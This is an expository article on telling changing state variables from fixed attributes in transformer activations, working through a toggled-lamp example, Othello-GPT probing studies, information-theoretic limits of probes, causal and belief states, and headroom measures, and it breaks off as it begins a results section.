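# Telling changing state variables from fixed concept features in neural network activations

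## State variables, fixed attributes and the Othello model

A neural network that processes a sequence, such as words or game moves, converts it into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Some carry information about things that stay the same throughout the sequence, such as the city a landmark is in, and others about things that change, such as which discs on a game board are currently black. Researchers look for both kinds of information with a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations, and this can work equally well for either kind. A successful prediction therefore does not establish that the network tracks a changing world, because the property may be fixed or already evident from the input.

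### Tokens, layers, features and probes

Most networks in this line of research are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and can be whole moves in a model of a board game. It is trained to predict the next token from all the tokens so far, which make up the network's history.

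Each token starts out as a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work within a single position, where they combine the information attention has brought and add associations from the network's weights, the numbers set by training. The residual stream is the vector that the transformer keeps at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, the network turns the result into a probability for each possible next token.

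A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some property of the input. The further a vector lies along the direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one direction responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Researchers found it without labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

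To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at a chosen layer, labels each recording with the true value of some property, and trains a small classifier or regression to predict the label. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant; a positive score counts as "present". Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, give the usual interpretation that an accurate probe suggests the activations encode the property. But the researcher supplies the labels, and a probe with enough capacity can learn to compute a property that the network itself never computes.

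### A lamp with one switch

A state variable is a quantity whose current value depends on its previous value and the latest event. As an update rule,

s(t) = U(s(t−1), x(t)),

where s(t) is the value after step t, x(t) is the token at step t, and U is the rule that combines them. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, use the same equation for any system that evolves under outside input. A fixed attribute has no update rule. It is a property of an entity, or of a whole sequence, and no token changes it.

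State variables and fixed attributes usually occur together. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid world in which an agent walks between two rooms. The agent's next cell depends on its current cell and its action. For example, if it moves right and no wall is in the way, it ends up one column to the right. The door opens when the agent steps on a button. The walls stay in place for the whole episode.

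A smaller world illustrates the differences. A red lamp is initially off. Token T toggles it and token N leaves it unchanged, so U(s, T) = not s and U(s, N) = s. The lamp is off after TNT and on after TNN. The table tracks five quantities through both sequences, which share their first two tokens.

| Quantity | Start | T | TN | TNT | TNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lamp on? (state variable) | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
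| Colour (fixed attribute) | red | red | red | red | red |
| Toggled just now? (event marker) | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number of Ts (tally) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Has it ever been on? (fact about the past) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Anyone who asks whether a network tracks the lamp means the top row, but a readout could land on any of them.

An event marker is a representation that is active only when a change happens. The value of "toggled just now" depends only on the latest token, so it is "yes" both after T, when the lamp is on, and after TNT, when the lamp is off. A network may well need such a marker to update anything. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an example from networks trained on the board game Othello, a neuron that fires after a disc-flipping move and then changes the network's representation of the board.

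The tally is harder to classify. Strictly, it is also a state variable, because it has its own update rule (add one on T, leave it alone on N), but it is a different one from the lamp. The lamp is on exactly when the tally is odd, so activations that store the tally also store the lamp indirectly. Real networks hold such quantities together. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) examines a transformer that reads strings containing a symbol a and its inverse, which cancel each other. Separate linear probes on the output of the first block of layers recovered the number of a's, the number of inverses and the difference between them, all nearly exactly. Here the difference is the state and the counts are tallies. Since the difference is just one count minus the other, a linear probe for it would succeed even if the network stored only the counts.

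The answer to "Has it ever been on?" also follows an update rule, but it changes at most once. In the table, it differs from the lamp's current state only after TNT. A researcher who tested a probe on sequences with few second toggles could easily mistake one variable for the other.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changing quantities by how their new values arise, using examples from programming. A program can write a constant once (let x = 4), overwrite a variable (x = 4, later x = 2), compute the new value from the old (x = x + 5), or set one variable from another (x = y). "Has it ever been on?" behaves like the constant, because nothing alters it after the first T. A lamp with separate "on" and "off" buttons would behave like the overwritten variable, and one could learn its state from the last button press alone. The toggled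 lamp's new state depends on its old one, so no single earlier token determines it, which makes it a better test of tracking than the two-button lamp.

### Fixed quantities with moving estimates

Some cases are mixed, because an estimate of a fixed attribute can itself be a state variable. Suppose the lamp is red or green with equal probability and the input never states which, but contains reports of the colour that are each right four times in five. After one report of "red" the probability of red is 0.8. After two it is about 0.94, and after one "red" and one "green" it is back at 0.5. The colour stays the same throughout, while the estimate follows an update rule in which each "red" report adds ln 4 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of red divided by that of green) and each "green" report subtracts ln 4. A readout that changes along the sequence therefore does not by itself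 imply that anything in the world changed.

Mozer and colleagues make a related point with a guessing game. One player thinks of a number between 1 and 100 and answers "higher" or "lower" to each guess. The number stays fixed while the range of possible numbers narrows. Google's model Gemini 3, playing the one who picks the number, answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number satisfies all three answers. The walls in the grid world of Andreoni and colleagues can work the same way. If the agent tries to move right but stays in the same cell, the next cell must contain a wall. The evidence for the wall arrives at a particular moment, although the wall was there all along.

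Two further studies built the mixed case on purpose. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers on lists of simulated scientific studies. Each list has one hidden number, the amount by which the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer from the reported results to weight each study properly. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a cruder estimate. One coordinate of its networks' activations is positive or negative depending on which value of a hidden cause the observations support, and zero when they conflict. This coordinate does not depend on how many observations agree, so it takes three values where the ideal estimate would take five.

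### What "updating" means in a transformer

A standard transformer does not update a state variable by overwriting a stored value. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the activations at position 3 cannot depend on token 4 or anything after it. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that what an earlier position provides to attention stays the same at all later steps. To change this, it introduces a variant that revises part of what earlier positions provide. *StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same property when it reads activations from the records of AI agents, because appending new events leaves the earlier vectors unchanged.

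In the lamp world, a network that tracks the lamp through TNT encodes "on" at positions 1 and 2 and "off" at position 3. The "on" at position 1 remains there. "Updating" means that a later position carries a different value, so a researcher has to probe successive positions to observe it. Attention can still read the old values, so a later position can retrieve a stale value as easily as a current one.

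Every transformer obeys an update rule in a loose sense. *Trace as State* (2026) treats everything the network has stored so far as one large working state, to which each new token appends entries. The next state is then a fixed function of the current state and the new token. This is correct, but because the stored entries cover the whole history, it holds for any transformer, whatever it has learned, and so gives no information about the lamp.

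Nor does a correct value at every position reveal how the network arrived at it. Mozer and colleagues distinguish looking up past tokens from maintaining a state. A network could take the previous value and apply U to it at each step. It could also compute the current value from the whole history at once, as

s(t) = g(s(0), x(1), …, x(t)),

where for the lamp g only has to decide whether the number of Ts is odd. Probes could return the same answers in both cases. Whether a quantity is a state variable is a fact about the world that the sequence describes, and the network's method of getting its value is a separate matter.

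### Othello and Othello-GPT

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from one board game. Two players place discs, black on one side and white on the other, on a board of eight by eight squares. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. According to World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank at least one opposing disc: the new disc and another of the same colour must stand at the two ends of an unbroken line of the opponent's discs, which may run along a row, a column or a diagonal. The player then turns all the outflanked discs over. If White already has a disc at the left of a row and places another at the right, the line changes like this:

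```
W B B B .     before the move
W B B B W     White places a disc
W W W W W     the three black discs turn over
```

A player who cannot outflank any opposing discs forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs showing their color wins.

The opening moves show why disc colour is a state variable. In the official sample game, Black plays C4, which turns the white disc on D4 black. White replies with C3, which turns it white again. The disc has changed colour twice in two moves, though neither move was played on D4. Players never remove a disc, so a square's occupancy changes at most once, like the answer to "has it ever been on?" Anyone can determine occupancy by checking whether the square appears in the list of moves, but determining colour requires following the game.

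Researchers can describe a disc's colour as black or white, or as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move. Mine/theirs coding only relabels the discs, but it affects what counts as a change. A black disc that nobody turns over stays black, but it alternates between "mine" and "theirs" as the turn passes between players.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game, using only lists of moves. They gave it no rules, picture of the board or information about which squares are neighbours. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The four central squares have no tokens because discs occupy them from the start, so D4 in the example above never appears in the input. The network has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per position. The main version was trained on 20 million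 synthetic games of legal but otherwise random moves. Since these games follow no strategy, predicting the next move well depends mainly on knowing which moves are legal, and legality depends on the board. The researchers trained a second version on human championship games, of which they had collected about 140,000.

Li and colleagues checked the result by taking the network's top prediction at every step of games it had not seen. The version trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memory of particular games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training set every game that begins with C5, one of the four possible openings and so a quarter of all games. (The paper counts rows from the opposite edge to the official rules, so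 its openings C5, D6, E3 and F4 are the official C4, D3, E6 and F5.) They note that different move orders can lead to the same board, so some positions from the removed games may still have appeared in training.

Othello-GPT looks less accurate under a stricter measure. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it assigns to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice, and averaged the total over 1,000 games. This average stays low but grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

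### Static and dynamic understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish fixed from changing things in asking whether language models understand anything. One kind of understanding they propose is "state-of-the-world understanding", in which a network represents how things contingently are, and they divide it into static and dynamic forms. Static understanding consists of unchanging factual associations, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Training fixes these associations, mostly in the MLP layers, and the network recalls them when the subject comes up. Dynamic understanding involves updating an internal model of the world as the network reads, in response to changes in the world. Their example is Othello-GPT. They prefer Othello to chess because a list of chess moves shows directly that a black knight is now on D4, whereas an Othello disc that was black when placed on E5 three moves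 ago may no longer be black.

Evidence that networks represent changing state variables comes from Othello-GPT. Probes recover the board from its activations, and edits to the represented board change the moves it predicts. However, Othello is a closed world with 64 squares and perfect information, so a network that can track the board may not be able to track anything more open-ended.

Their distinction does not exactly match the one between fixed attributes and state variables, because it depends partly on where the information comes from. Marie Curie's profession is already stored in the network's weights before it processes any input. If the first sentence of a story says that a lamp is red, the colour is just as fixed, but the network has to get it from the text. A probe that recovers information specific to the current input has therefore not necessarily found a state variable.

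Surveys often present results on state variables and fixed attributes together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, discusses Othello-GPT alongside Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can decode the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the language model Llama-2. The two findings mainly share a method, since a city's coordinates do not change over the course of a sentence the way an Othello board changes over the course of a game.

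### Three tests and a confound

Three tests can separate the cases. The first is to follow the readout through a sequence and see whether it changes when, and only when, the world changes. The second is to compare matched histories, which are either different token sequences that lead to the same state or similar sequences that lead to different states. TTN and NNN both end in N and leave the lamp off, so a readout of the lamp should agree on them, while a tally or a record of whether the lamp was ever on would not. TNT and TNN differ in one token and should give different readouts. The third is to test whether the network uses the representation to predict. The researcher edits the activations so that they represent a different state, then checks whether the prediction changes to match.

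The main confound is that the network's input, the moves of an Othello game, completely determines the board. Li and colleagues remark that it is easy to write a program that computes the board from the moves. Activations may therefore contain only an input record, which is stored information about the input, and a probe could compute the board from it even though the network has not. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) guards against this by requiring that a "world model" not be a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. Garg proposes a way to measure the problem. The floor is the score that a predictor reaches from a declared simple summary of the input, without the network's activations, and the headroom is the gap between the floor and the best score possible from the full input. A probe score at or below the floor does not show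 that the activations add anything to the summary. The confound also affects tests of whether the probe's output changes at the right moments and agrees across histories that end in the same position, because a probe powerful enough to replay the game would pass both. Editing the activations gives stronger evidence because the moves in the input stay the same, but the researcher still has to show that the edit changed the represented board and not the stored moves.

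## Theory: what a predictor must remember about its history

Both the state and the network's activations are functions of the history. If no two histories produce the same activations, the activations determine the history and therefore the state, even in an untrained network.

### The data-processing inequality

Let X be the history, S the state and R the activations. The mutual information between S and R,

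I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R),

is the amount by which knowing R reduces the uncertainty H about S, measured in bits. The network computes R from X alone, so

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; X).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing data can lose information about another variable but cannot add any. If different histories always produce different activations, X is also a function of R. Then I(S; X) ≤ I(S; R) as well, so the two quantities are equal.

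*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to Google's language model BERT. It shows that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. It concludes that a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about the network.

Their argument assumes that no two sentences share activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost always holds. In a standard transformer with smooth components and random starting weights, two different inputs have zero probability of producing the same final vector at the last position, either before training or after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several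 language models and found no pair that produced the same vector. Their search algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from one layer's activations in GPT-2 Small.

Nikolaou and colleagues consider this result helpful for probing, because a failed probe can no longer be blamed on missing information. But the theorem also makes a successful probe much less informative, because even an untrained Othello-GPT would almost certainly encode every move, and therefore the board, implicitly in its last vector.

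Garg calls the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. For the lamp, the ceiling is 1 because the tokens fully determine its state, so the headroom depends only on the summary chosen for the floor. When T and N are equally likely, the latest token alone gives no information about the lamp after the first step, so the floor is 0. If the summary is the number of Ts, the floor is 1 and there is no headroom.

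### Easy access

A claim that the network represents the state must therefore mean more than that the network contains the information. It can also mean that the state is easy to read off, that the network has discarded details of the history that no longer matter, or that it uses the state to predict.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain ease of access with an encrypted document. The encrypted and the readable versions carry the same mutual information with the document's topic, but only one of them is any use to a reader without the key. They conclude that probing should not try to estimate mutual information at all. They measure usable information instead, a quantity that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher first fixes a set V of permitted functions, such as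 all linear classifiers. H_V(S | R) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any function in V can achieve when predicting S from R, and H_V(S) is the lowest loss without R. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | R).

Computation can create usable information, although the data-processing inequality means it cannot increase mutual information. For example, after two random tokens, the lamp is off if they were NN or TT and on if they were NT or TN. No weighted sum of the two tokens separates these cases, so a linear classifier can do no better than assign 50% probability to each state, and the tokens contain 0 bits of usable information about the lamp. If a layer of the network then writes the lamp's state along one direction, the activations contain 1 bit of usable information. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after that layer.

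The answer depends on V. If V included programs that count Ts, the raw tokens would already score 1 bit. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

In practice, too, probes can miss information that activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet the estimates of this information were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, because even strong probes, trained on limited data, failed to extract all of it.

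### Causal states

The lamp's state can be easy to read from a network's activations even when they also store every token, so easy access does not show that the network has discarded anything. Determining which details a predictor can forget without predicting worse requires knowing what the future depends on.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group histories by their futures. Two histories x and x′ are equivalent if

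P(future | x) = P(future | x′),

that is, if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. The resulting classes are the causal states. "Causal" here has nothing to do with cause and effect in the usual statistical sense, and *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) uses the name "predictive states" to avoid the confusion.

A predictor given only the current causal state predicts as well as one given the whole history, and merging any two causal states would make its predictions worse. If two histories give the same distribution over future tokens, they still do after the same token is added to both. The current causal state and the next token therefore determine the next causal state, so the causal state is a state variable.

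An older version of this idea, named after John Myhill and Anil Nerode, applies to sequences governed by rules and doesn't use probabilities. Two histories are Myhill-Nerode equivalent if exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. The number of equivalence classes is finite exactly when a finite-state machine can recognise the allowed sequences, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. Researchers have since used this equivalence to build metrics for sequence models.

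Two histories can allow the same continuations with different probabilities, so grouping histories by their allowed continuations can differ from grouping them by the probabilities of those continuations. In Othello-GPT's synthetic games the two groupings are the same, because every legal move is equally likely and the legal continuations therefore determine all the probabilities.

### What the lamp's future depends on

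Suppose the text about the lamp consists of random Ts and Ns, interrupted at random moments by true reports. The number of classes the histories fall into depends on what the reports are about.

| What the text reports | Classes of histories | What a predictor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | nothing |
| Whether the lamp is on | 2 | the lamp's state |
| Whether it has ever been on | 2 | whether any T has occurred |
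| Both of these | 3 | never on, on now, or off again |
| The number of Ts so far | one for each number | the tally |

If the sequence includes reports of whether the lamp is on, TTN and NNN belong to the same class. Both can be followed by the report "off", or by a T and then the report "on". TNT and TNN belong to different classes, because "off" can follow TNT but not TNN. Without reports, every string of Ts and Ns is equally likely after every history, so all histories form a single class. Training on prediction then gives a network no reason to track the lamp, even though the lamp still goes on and off as before.

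The lamp's state can matter for prediction even without explicit reports. If whoever works the switch is more likely to press it while the lamp is on, the lamp's state changes the odds of the next T, and the histories again fall into at least two classes.

### Coarser than the world

The world can thus contain distinctions that never affect the text. Suppose token A toggles one lamp and token B toggles another, giving four combinations of on and off. If the text shows only whether the lamps match, there are two causal states, because either token switches between a match and a mismatch. A network could then predict perfectly without representing the state of either lamp. If the text instead shows whether both lamps are on, there are four causal states, because any two combinations can be told apart after some sequence of toggles.

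Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, make the general point that a simulator's state contains everything needed to generate the observations, so the causal state can be no finer than the simulator's state. Even in standard Othello, it is sometimes coarser. When the last square is filled, no move can follow, so all full boards fall into one causal state regardless of who won. The extreme case is a version without flipping, in which a disc's square determines its colour and a predictor never has to represent colour separately.

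The argument applies only when the state in question includes everything that affects how the text continues. In synthetic Othello games, the board and the player to move are enough. In championship games they may not be, because strong play and blunders can lead to the same board, and the players will probably continue differently. The causal state then also includes information about the players, so it distinguishes some histories that lead to the same board.

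Brodjian and colleagues also tested a way to make the causal state finer. They trained transformers on a simulated world of two moving discs, with only a row of light readings as input. Edits based on probes for the discs' positions mostly failed to change the network's prediction correctly. The researchers then presented each new frame from a different viewpoint, and fixed the network's activations before giving it the next viewpoint. Those activations had to support predictions from every possible viewpoint, so more information about the discs' positions mattered for prediction. On a scale from −1 (the prediction still matches the unedited world) to +1 (it matches the edited one), one editing method improved from +0.21 to +0.55 and another from −0.07 to +0.42 in the version with eight light readings. The gain disappeared when the network could access the whole history after receiving the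 viewpoint, as the theory predicts.

### A definition of a world model

Causal states describe what the task requires. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define what it would mean for a particular network to contain a model of the world. They split the network at some layer and draw the following diagram:

```
tokens X ---f1---> activations Z ---f2---> output Y
   ^                     |
   | α                   | g
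   |                     v
world W ---φ1--->     model M
```

The world W produces the tokens through an observation function α. The network's earlier layers, f1, turn the tokens into activations, and its later layers, f2, turn the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model M if there are functions φ1 and g such that

φ1(w) = g(f1(α(w)))

for every state w of the world. For the lamp, φ1 looks at the lamp and gives 1 for on and 0 for off, and g is a probe. The equation requires that probing the activations gives the same answer as looking at the lamp.

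Without further conditions, almost any network would qualify because of the data-processing inequality. Li and colleagues therefore require φ1 and g to be simple, for example by allowing only linear probes. They remark that success with a complicated g would mostly reflect the input data.

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" if no function as simple as the probe g computes it directly from the input. If g is linear, the toggled lamp passes this test, since no linear function of the tokens separates NN and TT from NT and TN. The tally fails because it is a sum over the tokens, and "Has it ever been on?" fails because a linear classifier can check whether that sum is above zero. The two-button lamp also fails if every token is a button press. Activations usually have many more dimensions than the input, which gives a linear probe more freedom, so Li and colleagues suggest a comparison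 with a random network when the sizes differ greatly.

A world model is "emergent" if no simple function computes it from the output. The lamp with reports is a borderline case under this definition. When a report is due, the network outputs the lamp's state, so finding that state just before the output is unsurprising. While more Ts and Ns are due, the output doesn't depend on the lamp's state, so a readout of the lamp at those positions would be emergent. A better test is to use two lamps and report whether both are on, because the output "not both" is consistent with three combinations of lamp states.

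Finally, a world model is "causal" if it determines the output or some aspect of it. A network might store the lamp's state along one direction but predict reports by counting Ts somewhere else. The probe would recover the state from that direction, but editing the state there would not change the network's predictions.

These conditions deal with trivial models and unused ones, but they do not require anything to change. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work and ask only for a representation of the world's current state. Suppose the lamp were red whenever the first two tokens match and green otherwise. A readout of its colour could meet every condition, even though the colour would stay fixed from the third token on.

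### Belief states

The history does not always determine the state. The predictor can then only keep a probability, as with the unreliable reports of the lamp's colour, but now the state may also change between reports. Suppose the lamp starts off, and before each report it switches by itself, unseen, with probability 0.1. The reports are again right four times in five. After one, two and three reports of "on", the probability that the lamp is on is 0.31, 0.68 and 0.88.

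A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given the history. If η is the current distribution, written as a row of numbers, the distribution after token x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**).

Entry (i, j) of the table T(x) is the probability that the world moves from hidden state i to hidden state j and emits x. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one, and the **1** in it is a column of ones. Researchers can use this rule to calculate the correct belief state for any history and then look for it in a network.

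In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by hidden Markov models. These models move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The transformers had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The researchers then used linear regression to try to recover the correct belief state from the activations.

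Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all histories form a fractal. The regression recovered this fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the examples, it still worked on new data. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of fitting a shape to many dimensions.

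The belief is a function of the history, so the data-processing argument applies here as well. The best answer to it is that the regression error fell during training. If each history had its own activations from the start, those activations already determined the belief, and training only made it linearly readable.

In Mess3, however, different beliefs also imply different predictions for the next token, so the network may have represented little more than its own output. The second process removes this ambiguity. It repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A predictor that starts at an unknown point in the pattern can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but followed distances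 between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had kept differences between beliefs that would matter only for later predictions. The full arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992), each from a separate part of the residual stream. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with one from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the correct prediction for the new belief. The method did not work for every process they tried.

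Storing beliefs about each part separately also takes far fewer numbers. A joint distribution over ten lamps takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers, while ten separate probabilities take 10. Shai and colleagues note that in a game like Othello each belief state corresponds to a board, and that a space with one dimension for every possible board would be far too large for the residual stream. Storing each square separately takes 128 numbers, two for each of the 64 squares because a square has three possible values, and this fits easily within Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. It also loses no information, because the moves determine every square.

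### More than the minimum

This theory does not predict what a given network will do. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) states that any summary good enough for optimal prediction must determine the causal state, but may contain more. For example, three networks could all predict the lamp's reports perfectly. One stores whether the lamp is on, another stores the number of Ts, and a third keeps the tokens and counts the Ts only when a report is due. Their predictions are identical, so the training objective does not favour any of them.

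A recurrent network has to pass everything it remembers through one state vector, so it can predict optimally only if that vector determines the causal state. Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can look up earlier tokens as needed, so it doesn't have to gather everything relevant at each position.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training objective to next-token prediction. They train the transformer to produce activations from which a small second network can predict the next position's activations, given only the next token. They prove that if the transformer meets both objectives perfectly, its activations become a belief state, which they define as any summary sufficient to predict the future. Almost any transformer already meets this definition,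 because by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem its last vector identifies the entire history. The extra training adds a simple update rule, because the small network has to compute each new state from the old one and the latest token.

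## Probing studies and the information already in the move history

Even an untrained Othello-GPT's activations almost certainly contain enough information to reconstruct the board, so a probe's score is informative only when compared with another score. Studies of Othello-GPT differ mainly in which comparison they make.

### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained probes at each of Othello-GPT's eight layers to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. They used both linear probes and small nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, and tested them on a held-out fifth of the data. For comparison, they trained the same probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

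| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so even the random network's activations help the probe somewhat. Li and colleagues expected this, because any network preserves some information about the moves. They gave more weight to the difference between the networks. Adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helped on the random network, but it removed more than nine tenths of the errors on the network trained on synthetic games. If the probe had been working out the board from stored moves, it should have improved as much on the random network. They concluded that the trained network probably represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

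The argument has a gap, because a probe could do better on the trained network than on a random one even if the trained network had never computed a flip. A random network scrambles the moves, and training might only change the network so that it stores them in a more orderly way.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, comparing black/white labels with mine/theirs labels. Their linear probe for black, white and empty never got above 75.0% accuracy. With mine/theirs labels, a linear probe reached 90.9% in the earliest layer and 99.6% in the best one, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear black/white probe.

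Converting between the two codings takes a multiplication. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let p be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × p is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and p gives this product, for the same reason that no weighted sum of two tokens gives the lamp's state. A linear probe for black and white therefore fails on a network that stores m along one direction, even if the network also stores p. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which explains the earlier results. The nonlinear probes were doing some computation of their own, but only one conversion per square, not a replay of the game.

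Occupancy accounts for most of what the linear black/white probe did get right. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention layer. For this, attention only has to copy the names of the played squares forward. In the sample of positions that Garg later used, 46% of squares are empty. Perfect information about occupancy, plus a coin toss for the colour of each disc, would give an accuracy of

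0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

A linear black/white probe at about 75% is hardly better than this, although its score is far above the 46% for always answering "empty".

Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe for an event marker, which records the discs that the latest move flipped. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, rose from 74.8 in the earliest layer to 97.1 in the best one. The marker overlaps with the state because a disc that has just been flipped always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. But most of the opponent's discs were not flipped on the latest move, so neither readout can replace the other.

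### Measuring the headroom

The coin-toss calculation asks how much of a score the input explains without any flipping. Garg turns this question into a general method. The researcher names a target T (here, the state of one square), the full input I (the list of moves) and a restricted summary O of that input. For a numerical target, the floor is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O alone:

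floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T).

The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a target with categories, such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variation. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than the summary, and 1 means that it does as well as the full input allows. The value is negative if the probe does worse than the summary, which can easily happen when the probe is too simple for the network's coding.

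The lamp example shows how high a floor can be. Three tokens have eight possible histories. If the summary is the raw tokens and a linear rule reads them, the best rule predicts "on" when the history contains at most one T.

| Number of Ts | Histories | Lamp | Rule's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | NNN | off | on | 0 of 1 |
| 1 | TNN, NTN, NNT | on | on | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | TTN, TNT, NTT | off | off | 3 of 3 |
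| 3 | TTT | on | off | 0 of 1 |

The rule gets six of the eight histories right, and no linear rule does better. Among the four that begin with T, the answer depends on whether the other two tokens match. A linear rule cannot determine this, so it gets at least one of the four wrong. The same is true of the four that begin with N.

The floor is therefore 0.75, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.25. A probe on a network's activations could score 0.75, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and recover none of the headroom. A probe that scored 0.95 would recover (0.95 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 80% of it.

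The result depends on the predictor fitted to the summary as well as on what the summary contains. A decision tree given the same three tokens gets all eight histories right, so no probe could score higher. Garg fits several linear and nonlinear predictors to the summary, picks the best one on held-out data and reports its score as the floor. Garg also recommends choosing the summary before looking at any probe scores. Where no single choice is obviously right, researchers should report results for a series of summaries, each containing the one before.

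Headroom can disappear in two ways. The target may hardly depend on anything the summary leaves out, which raises the floor towards the ceiling, or the input may reveal little about the target, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. Garg's transformers were trained on lists of simulated studies. The target was the logarithm of the total weight that the studies in a list deserve, and the summary was the sampling variances the studies reported. On lists like those in training, the floor was 0.01, the ceiling 0.82 and the probe's score 0.64. On lists where sampling noise dominated, the floor was 0.09, the ceiling 0.47 and the probe's score 0.40. The share of the headroom recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score reflects the smaller amount of information these lists contained about the target rather than a worse representation.

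In Othello, the ceiling is always exactly 1, so only the floor needs estimating.

### The board as if no disc ever flipped

Garg ran the Othello-GPT released by Li and colleagues on 1,000 new games of random legal moves. Eight positions from each game, with 64 squares each, gave 512,000 examples. Garg fitted the floor predictors and the probes to the same games and scored them on the same separate test games.

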